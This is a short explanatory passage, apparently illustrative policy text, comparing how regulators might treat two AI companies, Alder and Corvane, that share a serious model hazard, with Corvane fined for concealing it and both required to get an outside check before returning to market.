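If inspectors find the same serious hazard at Alder and Corvane, each company has to stop offering its model until it fixes the hazard. Officials can help Alder's engineers, take the company's word that it will start repairs that afternoon, and perhaps impose no fine. They can give Corvane a written deadline, fine it for concealing the problem, and send the inspectors back sooner. Neither company should put its model back on the market until someone outside the company has checked the repair.
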